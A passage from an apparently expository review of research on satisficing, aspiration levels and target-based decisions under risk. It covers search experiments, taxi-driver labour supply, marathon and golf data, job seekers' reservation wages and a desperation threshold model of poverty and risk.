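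*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) combined BEAST with a machine-learning method. The method received BEAST's overall prediction and separate measures of its ingredients, including the signs of the payoffs and the chance that one option gives the better outcome. On choices13k, the combination predicted better than neural networks that learned only from the data. BEAST's ingredients are therefore still useful when a flexible model has thousands of problems to learn from. But the combination's success doesn't by itself show how much either of the two target-like ingredients contributed.

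### Predicting choices without describing how people make them

A formula can predict people's choices well even if they could not have been using it. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) asked 2,634 people to act as a supplier who could promote a product to one of two customers. Participants knew each customer's chance of buying and how much the promotion would raise it, and they earned a fixed amount per sale. About half of them also saw the resulting chances of making no sales, one sale or two.

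Prospect-theory models predicted choices well in both groups. Hong and colleagues consider them implausible for the group that didn't see the chances of each total, since those people would have had to work out the whole distribution before distorting it. The researchers then ran a computer search, partly guided by a language model, for short formulas that fitted the choices. The best formulas for this group used simple features, such as a customer's chance of buying after the promotion, rather than exact expected payoffs.

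One finding looks like a target effect. When a promotion would raise either of two customers' chances of buying by the same amount, people tended to choose the customer who was already more likely to buy. For example, if the chances were 60% and 20% and the promotion added 20 percentage points, people would tend to choose the customer at 60%.

| Promote to | Average sales | Chance of at least one sale | Chance of two sales |
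|---|---|---|---|
| The customer at 60% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| The customer at 20% | 1 | 76% | 24% |

Someone with a target of one sale should promote to the customer at 60%, and so should someone who dislikes variation in the number of sales. Someone who just picks the customer with the higher percentage would make the same choice.

The preference was only about half as strong in the group that saw the chances of each total, with standardised effects of 0.77 for small payoffs and 0.73 for large ones, compared with 1.46 and 1.76 in the other group. If people had been aiming for at least one sale, seeing the chance of no sales should have made the right choice easier to find, so most of them were probably using the percentages as a shortcut.

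### Preferences or errors

Shortcuts and mistakes may explain more than this one pattern. Oprea (2024) argued that much of what looks like a preference about risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth. The evidence came from comparing lotteries with riskless "mirrors". If a lottery offers a 10% chance of $25, its mirror pays 10% of $25 for certain, which is worth exactly $2.50 whatever a person thinks about risk.

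Participants valued lotteries and mirrors similarly, and both sets of valuations had the features that prospect theory describes. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the standard example that people will pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of $100, and more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. Oprea's participants made the same kinds of valuations for mirrors, which involve no risk.

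Random error can produce part of this pattern. Suppose someone gives the right value 70% of the time and otherwise names a random amount between $0 and $25. On average, this person values a 10% chance of $25 at $5.50 instead of $2.50, and a 90% chance at $19.50 instead of $22.50. They appear to love long shots and dislike small risks, even though they are indifferent to risk. They would value the mirrors the same way.

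Banki and colleagues (2025), in a comment on *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed the similarity between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing experiment. The similarity came from the 75% of participants who had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. These people rated plainly worse options above better ones 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. The other 25% largely valued the mirrors at what they were worth.

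In a short reply on Data Colada, Oprea denied having rejected prospect theory. The theory describes what people do, and researchers have long disagreed about what explains the behaviour. In a longer response, Oprea added that the critics had attacked claims that were neither made in the paper nor part of its argument that complexity influences how people value lotteries.

The reanalysis casts doubt on the claim that complexity explains most apparent risk preferences, since people who understood the task treated the mirrors differently from the lotteries. But error clearly affects the estimates in some model comparisons. In the Moldovan study, 31 of the 139 participants chose a plainly worse lottery at least once in two test problems. Those 31 had a 30% chance of being classed as using each lottery's own range of outcomes as a reference point, compared with 18% for everyone else. Some of the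 support for that reference point may therefore come from confused participants.

Oprea's method could also test whether a preference for winning is an error. In Zeisberger's first task, an experimenter could offer a mirror of each lottery, described as a quarter of each of its four outcomes, all paid together. The mirror of lottery A would pay €2.13 for certain, and the mirror of lottery B €3.63. Neither mirror can lose money, so if most people still chose A, they would be counting positive numbers. If they switched to B, their original choice would look more like a real preference for avoiding losses. Zeisberger's investment experiment already gives some support for a real preference, since people who knew each lottery's average return still put more money into the one that was less likely to lose.

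## Experiments on stopping at an acceptable option

Most of the experiments so far showed people a few gambles at once and asked which they preferred. Simon's satisficing is a rule for when to stop looking, while a target under risk is a rule for ranking gambles. A person can follow either rule without the other.

Suppose three envelopes contain different gambles: a sure 50, a coin flip for 100 or nothing, and a 60% chance of 60, otherwise nothing. Someone who needs 60 might open all three and take the 60% chance, which is using a target without satisficing. Someone else might accept the first gamble with an average payoff of at least 45, which could be the sure 50 or the coin flip. This person satisfices but has no target, since they would accept either gamble even though the sure 50 can never reach 60 and the coin flip reaches it half the time. A person could also combine the rules by accepting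 the first gamble with at least a 50% chance of paying 60 or more.

### Recording choices before they are final

Testing for satisficing requires knowing when people stopped looking. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, found a way to record this. They gave students at New York University lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, which averaged about $4 and could not exceed $35. Each amount was written in words as three or seven additions and subtractions, so students had to calculate its value.

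In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students missed the largest amount in 38% of 657 rounds and gave up an average of $3.12 per round. An observer who assumed they had compared every option would conclude they were careless or didn't much want the money.

In the main version, 76 students could change their selection at any time during two minutes. The computer then picked a random moment, and only the option a student had selected at that moment counted. Students didn't know the moment in advance, so they had good reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected. Caplin and colleagues call the record of these selections choice-process data.

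If students evaluate options one by one and get the sums right, every switch should be to a larger amount. About 94 to 97% of selections fitted this pattern when the sums had three operations, and 82 to 86% did when they had seven. The researchers set aside eight students whose switches were not clearly better than random, and estimated a reservation level for the other 68. This is the amount at which a student stops looking. They assumed that everyone facing the same kind of list had the same level r, with some random variation around it, so that a student holding an amount v stops with probability:

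$$P(\text{stop} \mid v) = \Phi(v - r)$$

If r is $9.54, a student holding $8 stops 6% of the time and one holding $10 stops 68% of the time. The estimate is the value of r that makes the observed decisions most likely. Students who later switched options counted as having continued. Students counted as having stopped only if they submitted their choice early and had not found the largest amount, because someone who already has the best option may keep looking without ever switching.

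| Options | Operations in each | Rounds in which students missed the best option | Reservation level | Decisions to stop or continue that fit the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | $9.54 | 90% |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | $11.18 | 87% |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | $9.95 | 78% |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | $15.54 | 82% |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | $10.84 | 78% |

If the students had stopped at random, their decisions would have fit the acceptable level 50% of the time. A fixed time limit doesn't explain the decisions either, because students who found a large amount straight away stopped quickly.

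Students settled for less when the sums were harder. Simon's theory predicts this, but so does optimal search, in which a person stops once the expected gain from evaluating another option is no longer worth the effort. Under optimal search, however, the reservation level shouldn't depend on the length of the list. If a student values money at face value, and we ignore the random payment time, a level of $9.54 is optimal when evaluating another option takes effort worth about 37 cents. A level of $15.54 is optimal only if that effort is worth about 8 cents, yet the sums were equally hard in both cases.

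Part of this rise may come from how the researchers identified stops. The best of 10 amounts averages about $12, so a student holding out for $12 would often reach the end of the list without finding it. If the student then chose the second-best amount by mistake, the researchers would count this as stopping at a low level. This should happen less often with 40 options, where the best amount averages about $17.

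Optimal search also predicts that the level should fall during the two minutes, since later selections were less likely to count. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of such a fall. They suggest that students were using a rule of thumb that works well enough in many settings, as Simon had proposed.

Much of what looked like error came from students stopping early. The researchers also fitted a model in which students look at every option but miscalculate. For the longest and hardest lists, this model predicted that students would miss the best option 44% of the time and lose $2.48 on average, but they missed it 81% of the time and lost $8.30. The model also predicted that students would switch to smaller amounts more often than they did.

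Miscalculation still played some part. Some students seemed to read down the list from the top, but they sometimes held an amount smaller than one they should already have passed, because they had either skipped options or miscalculated them. This happened in about 42% of cases with the harder sums and about 8% with the easier ones. The payment rule also affected the results. Students missed the best option 44% of the time on average when they were paid for the option they held at a random moment, compared with 40% in an ordinary task with a two-minute limit and 34% with no limit.

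Eye tracking gives a more direct record of what people examine. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked the eyes of people choosing under time pressure and found that they chose well among the items they had seen. The participants' stopping rule had features of both optimal search and satisficing.

### Paying people to meet their aspirations

Caplin and colleagues inferred the students' reservation levels from their behaviour. In *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments*, Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016) studied risky choices and asked people directly for their aspirations. In 18 tasks, each repeated once, 302 students in Rome divided money between a safe bond and a risky asset. Their decisions affected only their chance of winning €14 instead of €4, so the curvature of their utility for money could not matter.

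In one task, students had 3 units to divide between a bond, which repaid 0.29 per unit, and a risky asset. Putting 0.05 units into the risky asset gave them a 100% chance of winning the €14 if the market was good and an 86% chance if it was bad. Putting in 1 unit also gave them a 100% chance in a good market, but only a 58% chance in a bad one. Putting in more than 0.05 units therefore couldn't improve their chances, and it lowered them if the market was bad.

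Before investing, 146 of the students had to state what chance of the €14 would satisfy them in each kind of market. They won with the probability they had stated if their investment could deliver it, and otherwise had no chance of the €14 in that market. Students could therefore lose out by aiming too low as well as too high. Someone who invested 1 and aspired to 80% in a good market and 50% in a bad one would have those chances of winning, but would have no chance in a bad market if they had aspired to 60% there.

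In the 15 tasks where the bond paid something, students met both aspirations in 77 to 83% of decisions, depending on the group and on whether it was their first or second time through. Optimal satisficing also requires that neither aspiration could have been raised without lowering the other, which was almost never the case. Over 4,380 decisions, the aspiration for a good market equalled what the investment offered 178 times, and the aspiration for a bad market did so twice. Exact matches should be rare, because students had to read the chances off the height of a bar. But when students met an aspiration, they had typically asked for 25 to 31 percentage points less than they could have had in a good market, and 15 to 23 points less in a bad one.

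The high rate of meeting aspirations is weak evidence that people naturally satisfice. Students who missed an aspiration lost their whole chance of the prize in that market, while those who aimed slightly low lost little, so anyone unsure of the numbers had reason to aim low. Students could also try up to six investments before settling on one, so they could have met an aspiration without stopping at the first option that met it.

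Having to state aspirations seems to have made students' investments worse. Only 15 to 18% of their investments avoided needless risk, compared with 25 to 45% among students who simply invested.

### What final choices can show

Satisficing is much harder to detect when a researcher sees only people's final choices. Aguiar, Boccardi Chalela and Dean (2016), in *Satisficing and stochastic choice*, study a person with fixed preferences who looks through the options in a random order. If the order can vary in any way from one set of options to the next, satisficing fits every pattern of choices, because the person could have found all the options acceptable and taken whichever came first.

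To make satisficing testable, Aguiar and colleagues assume that every option has some chance of coming first and that the person is never indifferent between two options. Satisficing then implies two conditions. Choices can vary only among options that the person sometimes picks from every set containing them. The choices must also imply a consistent ranking, so if they rank one option at least as high as another, directly or through a chain of other options, no choice can rank it strictly lower. Any data that meet both conditions could have come from a satisficer.

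Suppose five flats are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to a renter, who views them in random order and takes the first one worth at least 5. If none is worth that much, the renter takes the best one. Each of the three acceptable flats is equally likely to be the first acceptable one viewed, so the renter takes each a third of the time and never takes the flats worth 4 or 2.

Suppose a learning system knows these values and fits the Boltzmann rule to the renter's choices, with reward equal to value. The best-fitting β is about 0.28, which makes the average value of the predicted choices equal the observed average of 8.

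| Value of flat | How often the renter takes it | Fitted Boltzmann rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 46% |
| 8 | 33% | 26% |
| 6 | 33% | 15% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% |
| 2 | 0% | 5% |

The fitted rule describes someone with weak preferences who often makes mistakes. For any two flats whose values differ by 2, it predicts that the renter will take the better one 64% of the time.

| Flats available | How often the renter takes the better one | Fitted Boltzmann rule |
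|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 50% | 64% |
| 6 and 4 | 100% | 64% |
| 4 and 2 | 100% | 64% |

A more flexible system could estimate a separate reward for each flat. It would match the renter's choices by giving the three acceptable flats equal rewards and the other two much lower ones. Its predictions would be accurate as long as the renter kept viewing flats in random order. But it would have inferred that the renter doesn't care whether a flat is worth 10 or 6, so its prediction would be wrong if the renter could compare those two flats side by side.

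The order of viewing can even reverse the learned preference. Suppose a website has three acceptable flats, worth 6, 8 and 10. It shows the flat worth 6 before the other two in 50% of searches, the flat worth 8 first in 30% and the flat worth 10 first in 20%. With β at 1, the system would give the flat worth 6 a reward 0.92 higher than the flat worth 10, and would recommend the worst acceptable flat.

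Aguiar and colleagues' method avoids this mistake. An observer who saw the renter choose from every pair and every set of three flats could work out that the flats worth 10, 8 and 6 are acceptable and that the renter prefers the 4 to the 2. The observer could not rank the three acceptable flats, because differences above the threshold don't affect the renter's choices.

Passing the test doesn't prove that someone satisfices. A renter who views every flat and picks at random among those tied for best would make the same choices. Choices that follow the Boltzmann rule also always pass, because the rule gives every option some chance of being chosen and so every option counts as acceptable.

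Satisficing is even harder to rule out if the threshold can change with the available options. Aguiar and Kimya (2019) show in *Adaptive stochastic search* that this version of satisficing can describe more patterns of choice than random utility models, in which people maximise a utility function that varies at random.

### Recovering the stopping rule from searches and clicks

A record of which options people looked at can settle some of these cases. In *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) predicts that a satisficer should choose the last option they looked at, unless they looked at all of them, and should be more likely to stop when the best option they have seen so far is better. A renter who views every flat and picks at random among the best would often go back to an earlier one.

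Search records can also improve predictions. *A Satisficing Choice Model* combines data on search and choice from an experiment with products and finds strong support for a satisficing stopping rule. Its model predicted held-out choices better than a standard multinomial logit, the economists' name for the Boltzmann rule.

Recent results fit simple stopping rules less well. Düll, Karle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Search Cost Models*, asked about 2,600 online workers to look for the lowest price of a fictitious product in up to 100 shops. Workers had to type in a 16-digit code to see each price, and they kept whatever they saved. In every version of the experiment, many went back to buy from an earlier shop, although workers with a fixed reservation price should have bought from the last one they visited. In several versions, the prices they saw also affected when they stopped, which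 should not have happened if they had decided in advance how many shops to visit.

Neither rule fully described how the workers searched, yet models based on each predicted the number of searches and the prices paid about equally well. A model's accuracy in predicting how long people search is therefore weak evidence that they follow its stopping rule. Düll and colleagues add that data from real markets are rarely detailed enough to identify people's beliefs about prices, their method of search and their search costs all at once.

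People may go back to an earlier shop because they are tired of searching, or because their reservation price has risen. *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level* (van Baal, 2026) proposes that the reservation price moves towards the lowest price seen so far. For example, a shopper who will pay €600 for a refrigerator finds one for €800 and becomes willing to pay €700. After seeing another for €1,000, the shopper will pay €750, and eventually buys one for €720. An online experiment with more than 400 people supported this account. A system that learned only from the purchase would infer that the shopper had been willing to pay €720 from the start.

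The available options can also change people's reservation level. *Choosing to search* (Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay, 2025) found that having a default option raised it and led people to better choices.

Click data add a further problem, because a click doesn't show how much the person learned. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives (2022)* shows how to use the click rates at each position in a list to work out the chance that people stop there, provided that nobody can click on a product before reaching it. This shows where people stop but not what they consider an acceptable product. To estimate preferences as well, economists usually assume that opening a product's page reveals everything the consumer didn't already know about its value, as in the standard model in *Pre-Training Estimators for Structural Models (2025)*.

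Sato and Shirakawa (2026), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, conclude that estimates of preferences and search costs are highly sensitive to this assumption. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to a shopper, who must open its page before buying, and opening the page takes effort equivalent to losing 0.1. If the page reveals the product's value, opening it is worthwhile unless the shopper already has an option worth more than 0.8. If the page reveals nothing, that threshold falls to 0.4. A shopper with an option worth 0.6 would therefore open the informative page and skip the uninformative one, even though their preferences and search cost are the same in both cases.

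## Field data on earnings, finishing times and other goals

A New York taxi driver who leases a cab for a 12-hour shift pays a fixed fee, keeps the fares and decides after each trip whether to look for another passenger or go home. Economists have argued since 1997 about whether drivers stop once they have earned a target amount for the day.

In standard economic theory, a driver should work longer on days when fares are plentiful, because each hour pays more and one good day barely changes the driver's lifetime wealth. A driver who stops at a daily target of $200 instead works 10 hours on a day that pays $20 an hour and only 8 hours on a day that pays $25. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, the percentage change in hours for each 1% rise in hourly earnings. A driver who always stops at a fixed target has an elasticity of −1.

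### The dispute over daily income targets

Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, analysed three samples of drivers' handwritten trip records, the larger two covering 1,044 and 712 shifts. The elasticity of hours worked with respect to the hourly wage was significantly negative in two of the samples, and averaged about −1 among inexperienced drivers. They concluded that drivers work towards a daily earnings target.

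Hourly earnings are the day's fares divided by the hours worked, so a mistake in the recorded hours makes hourly earnings wrong too. If a driver earned $200 in 10 hours but the record shows 9, the day looks both shorter and better paid than it was. Camerer and colleagues dealt with this by predicting each driver's hourly earnings from what other drivers earned that day. The elasticities in the two larger samples then ranged from −0.93 to −1.31. But this correction can't remove influences that affect all drivers. On the evening of a public holiday, for example, many drivers may stay at home, and those who work may find passengers easily but still want to finish early.

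The economist Henry Farber raised this objection in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005) and looked instead at the decision to stop after each trip. Using 584 trip sheets from 21 drivers, he found that hours worked mattered much more than money earned. After 8.5 hours, an extra $100 raised the chance of stopping by 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a target, since it is compatible with anything from a 2% fall to a 4% rise in the chance of stopping when earnings are 10% higher.

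In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, Farber (2008) then used the same kind of data to estimate drivers' targets from when they stopped work. Drivers were substantially more likely to stop once they reached the estimated target. However, each driver's target varied a lot from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. Farber concluded that targets like these were of little use for predicting behaviour.

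Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, used Farber's data but reached a different conclusion. They assumed that drivers aim for what they expect to earn, and set each driver's income target at their average earnings on previous shifts on the same day of the week. They also assumed a target for hours. After they controlled for driver, time, place and weather, passing the income target raised the chance of stopping after a trip by 5.6 percentage points, and passing the hours target raised it by 15.5 points. When they used a single average for all days of the week, these effects fell to 2.0 and 3.0 points, so the result depends heavily on how researchers choose the target.

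Crawford and Meng put more weight on another test, which compared shifts with a good first hour to shifts with a bad one. Only hours worked had a statistically significant effect on stopping after a good start, and only income did after a bad start. This would make sense if drivers usually stop at whichever target they reach second. But the estimated effects of income were almost identical, at 3.5 and 3.7 points for each extra $100. The estimated effect of hours differed more, at 2.8 points per hour after a good start and 0.5 after a bad one. An earlier version of the paper found the opposite pattern, which Crawford and Meng attribute to a flaw in how they had divided the shifts. Their theory could have explained that pattern too, by assuming that drivers stop at the first target they reach.

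By then New York's taxis were recording every trip electronically. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, used data on about 5 million shifts by 8,802 drivers from 2009 to 2013. Like Camerer and colleagues, he predicted each driver's hourly earnings from those of other drivers, but he found that drivers worked longer when hourly earnings were higher, with an elasticity of 0.59.

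Farber also tested a popular explanation for the shortage of taxis in the rain, that drivers reach their targets early and go home. There were about 7% fewer taxis on the street in rainy hours, but drivers were earning no more than usual. They spent more of each hour with passengers, but covered less distance because traffic was worse. Since the rain didn't help them reach a target sooner, Farber thinks some drivers stopped because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

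The positive elasticity rules out a strict target for most drivers, but a kink in utility at the target is harder to exclude. With a kink, drivers stop at the target only when hourly earnings are fairly close to what they expected. On a very bad day they give up before reaching it, and on a very good day they carry on past it. Farber derives the range in which the target should determine when they stop:

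$$\ln W^{e}-\frac{\ln(1+\alpha)}{1+\nu}\;<\;\ln W\;<\;\ln W^{e}-\frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{1+\nu}$$

Here W is hourly earnings, Wᵉ is what the driver expected, α is the strength of the kink and 1/ν is the elasticity without a target. If money below the target counts 1.5 times as much as money above it, α is 0.2. With 1/ν at 0.5, the formula implies a range from about 6% below expected earnings to 8% above, though the working paper gives a wider range for these values. Average earnings were within the formula's range on roughly nine days in ten, so we would expect an elasticity near −1 on most days. Farber found 0.38 on the half of days closest to expectations and 0.58 on the other half. The lower figure weakly suggests a target effect.

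### Targets that move during the shift

A day's elasticity combines two influences. High earnings so far may make a driver feel free to stop, but high earnings in the next hour are a reason to continue. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, tried to isolate the first influence using all the city's taxi trips in 2013, which covered more than 37,000 drivers. They compared stopping decisions among drivers who had worked equally long, accounting for each driver's habits, the time, the location and the weather.

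After 8.5 hours, a driver had a 13.2% chance of stopping at the end of a trip. Having earned 10% more that day (about $26) raised this chance to about 13.6%. The effect was much larger when the driver had earned the extra money recently.

| Hour in which the extra $26 arrived | Rise in the chance of stopping after 8.5 hours, relative to 13.2% |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1% |
| 4th | 1.0% |
| 5th | 3.6% |
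| 6th | 4.9% |
| 7th | 7.9% |
| 8th | 10.2% |

A fixed target can't explain this, because $26 brings the driver equally close to it whenever the money arrives. Thakral and Tô propose that the target itself moves towards what the driver now expects to earn:

$$R_t=\theta R_{t-1}+(1-\theta)E_t$$

R is the target after trip t, and E is the driver's updated expectation for the whole shift. The target stays fixed all day if θ is 1 and adjusts immediately if θ is 0, in which case a lucky fare has no effect on when the driver stops. They estimate θ at 0.84 per trip and calculate that the target absorbs about 40% of a surprise within an hour and 90% within four hours. An hour after an unexpected $26, the target has risen by about $10, so the driver is still $16 ahead of it. After four hours, the driver is about $3 ahead.

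This could explain why the targets Farber estimated were so unstable, and why he found only a small effect of total earnings, since most of a day's earnings arrived too early to matter. But a theory in which targets move is harder to disprove. Thakral and Tô note that if a researcher gave workers unexpected cash in the morning and they still worked a full day, their targets might have adjusted by the afternoon.

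Bessone and Pugliese (2021), in *Can income targeting be explained by dynamic sample selection?*, point out that workers can also appear to have an income target when they have none, because researchers can observe a stopping decision only among people who are still working. Suppose half of all workers are rested and half are tired. If the first hour pays badly, the tired workers go home and only the rested ones remain. If it pays well, everyone stays. Now suppose the second hour pays badly in both cases. The tired workers who stayed after the good first hour go home, but after the bad first hour only rested workers are left, and none of them stop. High earnings therefore seem to make people stop, although nobody has a target. This can happen even if the researcher sets the pay at random, and the effect can be strongest for recent pay.

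Bessone and Pugliese tested this with 452 data-entry workers in Chennai, India, whose piece rate switched at random between high and low during the day. Using the standard method, they found that higher earnings made workers more likely to stop, especially when the earnings were recent. They then looked only at people who had kept working through a period of low pay, because tired workers should already have stopped by then, whatever they had earned before. In this group, the effect disappeared. On days when workers had a strong incentive to stay until exactly 5 p.m., earnings didn't affect their effort or their breaks either.

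This is a serious challenge to the taxi findings, because accounting for a driver's usual habits doesn't account for unusual tiredness on a particular day. However, the correction can't measure the effect of pay in the immediately preceding period, and Thakral and Tô found that the most recent pay had the largest effect. It is still unresolved whether a moving target or tiredness explains more of the taxi data.

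Researchers can ask workers what they need instead of inferring the target from when they stop. For *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson collected data on hours, unexpected expenses and cash needs from 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya. Many of the drivers treated the cash they needed that day as their target. Dupas and Robinson suggest that because the job is so tiring, drivers may use the rule "earn enough for today" to keep themselves from quitting early. If so, a driver might keep using the target even when missing it by a little would do no harm.

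### Marathon times

Marathon runners often set goals at round numbers, such as finishing in under four hours. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2017), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, analysed 9,789,093 finishing times and found significant bunching just before round numbers. Some runners need to beat a certain time to qualify for the Boston Marathon, but the qualifying times vary by age and sex. The researchers concluded that neither these standards, nor pacesetters, nor the influence of other runners could explain the bunching. They attributed it to planning and to changes in effort near the finish line.

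The bunching is good evidence that people care about levels nobody pays them to reach, but much weaker evidence about the shape of their utility. Suppose that running x minutes faster than is comfortable takes x² units of effort, and that runners differ only in their comfortable times.

| Value of a faster time | Comfortable times of runners who finish in exactly 4:00 | Finishing times just after 4:00 |
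|---|---|---|
| Kink: each minute saved is worth 4 above four hours and 2 below | 4:01 to 4:02 | No gap |
| Jump: each minute saved is worth 2, with a bonus of 4 for finishing by 4:00 | 4:01 to 4:03 | Nobody finishes between 4:00 and 4:02 |

With the jump, a runner who would otherwise finish in 4:01 speeds up to get the bonus, which leaves a gap in finishing times just after four hours. But runners can't control their times to the second, and their goals and energy reserves differ. This variation would partly fill the gap, so a cluster of finishes just before four hours could come from either a jump or a kink.

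Finishing times are also weak evidence about how people choose between gambles. A runner who sprints to finish in 3:59 has shown that the goal is worth some extra effort. We don't know whether the same runner would start faster for a better chance of reaching it, at the risk of collapsing before the end. The taxi data have the same limitation, because drivers were choosing between more money and more rest.

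### Putting for par

Professional golf comes closer to a choice about risk. Each hole has a par, the number of strokes an expert should need. In most professional tournaments, only a player's total strokes count, so a putt saves one stroke whether it is for par or for a birdie (one stroke under par). Players should therefore approach both putts the same way.

Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, examined more than 2.5 million putts and found that professionals made birdie putts about 2 percentage points less often than comparable putts for par. They also hit birdie putts more softly. A soft putt is the cautious choice because it is less likely to roll far past the hole, though it is more likely to stop short. Players seem to take more risk, and perhaps more care, when a miss would leave them over par.

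A par putt is often the player's second on that green, so the player may have learned from the first. Pope and Schweitzer allowed for this and still found a difference. As with the marathon times, either a jump or a kink at par could explain the difference. The lower success rate on birdie putts may also reflect less concentration as well as more caution, so the 2-point gap doesn't measure how much risk players avoid.

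### Job seekers' wage aspirations

A job seeker's reservation wage, the lowest wage they would accept, may determine a single decision that affects their income for years, whereas taxi drivers and golfers face their targets many times a week. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026) tried to raise reservation wages in a randomised experiment with 52,465 people registered with France's public employment service.

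Researchers used earlier surveys to predict which job seekers were too pessimistic about their prospects. Some of these people received a message encouraging them to search harder and aim for better-paid jobs in the occupations they were already considering. It also included the wages they could reasonably expect and how much time others spent searching.

The message raised reservation wages by 1.9% on average. The increase was concentrated among people whose reservation wage had been below the benchmark in the message. The message also made people who had started with low reservation wages 5.3 percentage points more likely to take a job that paid more than their original minimum. The change in aspirations therefore seems to have affected which jobs people accepted.

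Standard search theory also includes a reservation wage, and predicts that it will rise when people learn that better offers are available. But Crépon and colleagues found that people's beliefs about the job market barely changed, and they conclude that the message gave people a new reference level for their aspirations. This is plausible, though small changes in belief are hard to measure in a survey. The message also encouraged people to search more. They searched for an extra 0.9 hours a week on average, which can lead to better-paid jobs without any change in aspirations.

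Higher aspirations can prolong a job search. Crépon and colleagues report that when Altmann and colleagues (2026) gave German job seekers information about wages, the job seekers raised their reservation wages but took longer to find work. The French message targeted people whose expectations were too low, and it combined the wage benchmark with encouragement to search. Among those who had been searching little, it raised the chance of finding a job by 2.9 percentage points.

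## Surveys of people close to the level of basic needs

People can't lower a need threshold such as rent the way a job seeker can lower a reservation wage. If need thresholds affect choices outside the laboratory, the effect should be clearest among people who have barely enough to live on.

Researchers disagree about whether poverty makes people avoid risk, because they can't afford a loss, or take risks, because they have little left to lose. Du Buisson de Courson gives an example of each. Among 17,000 Swedes, poorer people were less likely to hold risky assets such as shares, even after accounting for how much each person invested overall. But in US states with lotteries, adults in the poorest 1% of zip codes spend an average of $600 a year on tickets, compared with $150 in the richest 1%, although each dollar spent returns only about 70 cents.

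### The desperation threshold model

The desperation threshold model allows for both kinds of behaviour. It predicts that people who can only just meet their basic needs will avoid risk, because a loss would leave them without something essential, while those who already fall short will take risks, because losing a little more makes little difference and a gain might be enough to meet their needs. Stephens's foraging animals and the players of laboratory games with a minimum score face the same problem.

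de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, write the model as a utility function:

$$U(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}+\frac{x}{50}\,\mathbf{1}_{x>0}$$

Here x is how far a person's resources are above or below the threshold. The first term is a logistic curve, which rises smoothly from almost 0 to almost 1 around the threshold. The second term adds a small, steady amount for extra money, but only above the threshold.

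De Courson and colleagues give no unit for x, but they place the switch between caution and risk-taking about €400 below the threshold. The function gives roughly that figure if x is in tens or hundreds of euros, but only about €50 if x is in single euros. The figures here are calculated in hundreds, which puts most of the step within €200 of the threshold on either side. Moving up the full step is worth as much as an extra €5,000 would be to someone who has already met their needs.

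Their survey asked people to choose between a sure sum and a 50% chance of €800. The prediction is easiest to see if the step is sudden and nothing else matters. Like the tenant with the rent to pay, someone who is €300 short will take any sure sum of €300 or more and turn down any smaller one. The gamble is therefore worth exactly the amount they lack, up to €800. The smooth function gives similar values below the threshold:

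| Resources compared with the threshold | Sure sum worth as much as a 50% chance of €800 |
|---|---|
| €1,000 above | €400 |
| €200 above | €196 |
| €50 above | €135 |
| €200 below | €245 |
| €400 below | €415 |
| €600 below | €585 |
| €800 below | €690 |

As resources fall, the gamble's value drops from €400, its average payoff, to about €135 just above the threshold, and then climbs well past €400. This is the V-shape the model predicts. The switch to risk-taking comes below the threshold because the gamble can only add money. The model therefore predicts that some people who fall short, such as someone who is €200 short, will still play safe.

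### Risk preference and risk response

All the rows in the table use the same utility function, so if the person with €50 to spare and the person who is €600 short swapped bank balances, they would also swap choices. They have the same taste for risk and choose differently only because of their circumstances. De Courson and colleagues call this kind of behaviour a "risk response", a term they credit to the economist Travis Lybbert.

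A change in risk preference would be a change in the utility function. Someone who had come to enjoy gambling would keep gambling after paying the rent, and would also gamble for sums too small to help with it. A risk response, by contrast, should end when the need does. An analyst who sees only the answers of the person who is €600 short could easily conclude that they love risk, and so expect them to keep gambling after a pay rise.

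The distinction also affects which questions a survey should include. People's answers about whether they are generally willing to take risks are more stable than their choices between hypothetical gambles, and better predict behaviour such as smoking and migration. But the model makes no prediction about those answers, because it describes how people react to their current situation.

### A year of monthly surveys in France and Britain

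De Courson and colleagues tested the model on 232 French and 240 British adults, who received a survey every month from September 2022 to August 2023 and completed ten of the twelve on average. People on low incomes made up a larger share of the sample than of either country's population. Each survey included seven hypothetical choices between the 50% chance of €800 and a sure sum, which rose from €100 to €700 in steps of €100. Participants took the gamble 2.3 times on average, while someone who cared only about the average payoff would take it three or four times.

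The researchers measured resources in two ways. The objective measure was the log ratio of a household's monthly income to its spending on housing, water, energy and residence taxes. The subjective measure combined answers to three questions about how much people felt at risk of destitution, losing a suitable home and losing a suitable job. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.27.

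They then looked for the V-shape by fitting polynomial curves and a segmented model (two straight lines that meet at a turning point).

| Measure of resources | Polynomial curves | Segmented model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A straight line fitted best | Risk-taking rose with resources above the turning point, but the slope below it was close to zero. Only about 1% of answers were below it. |
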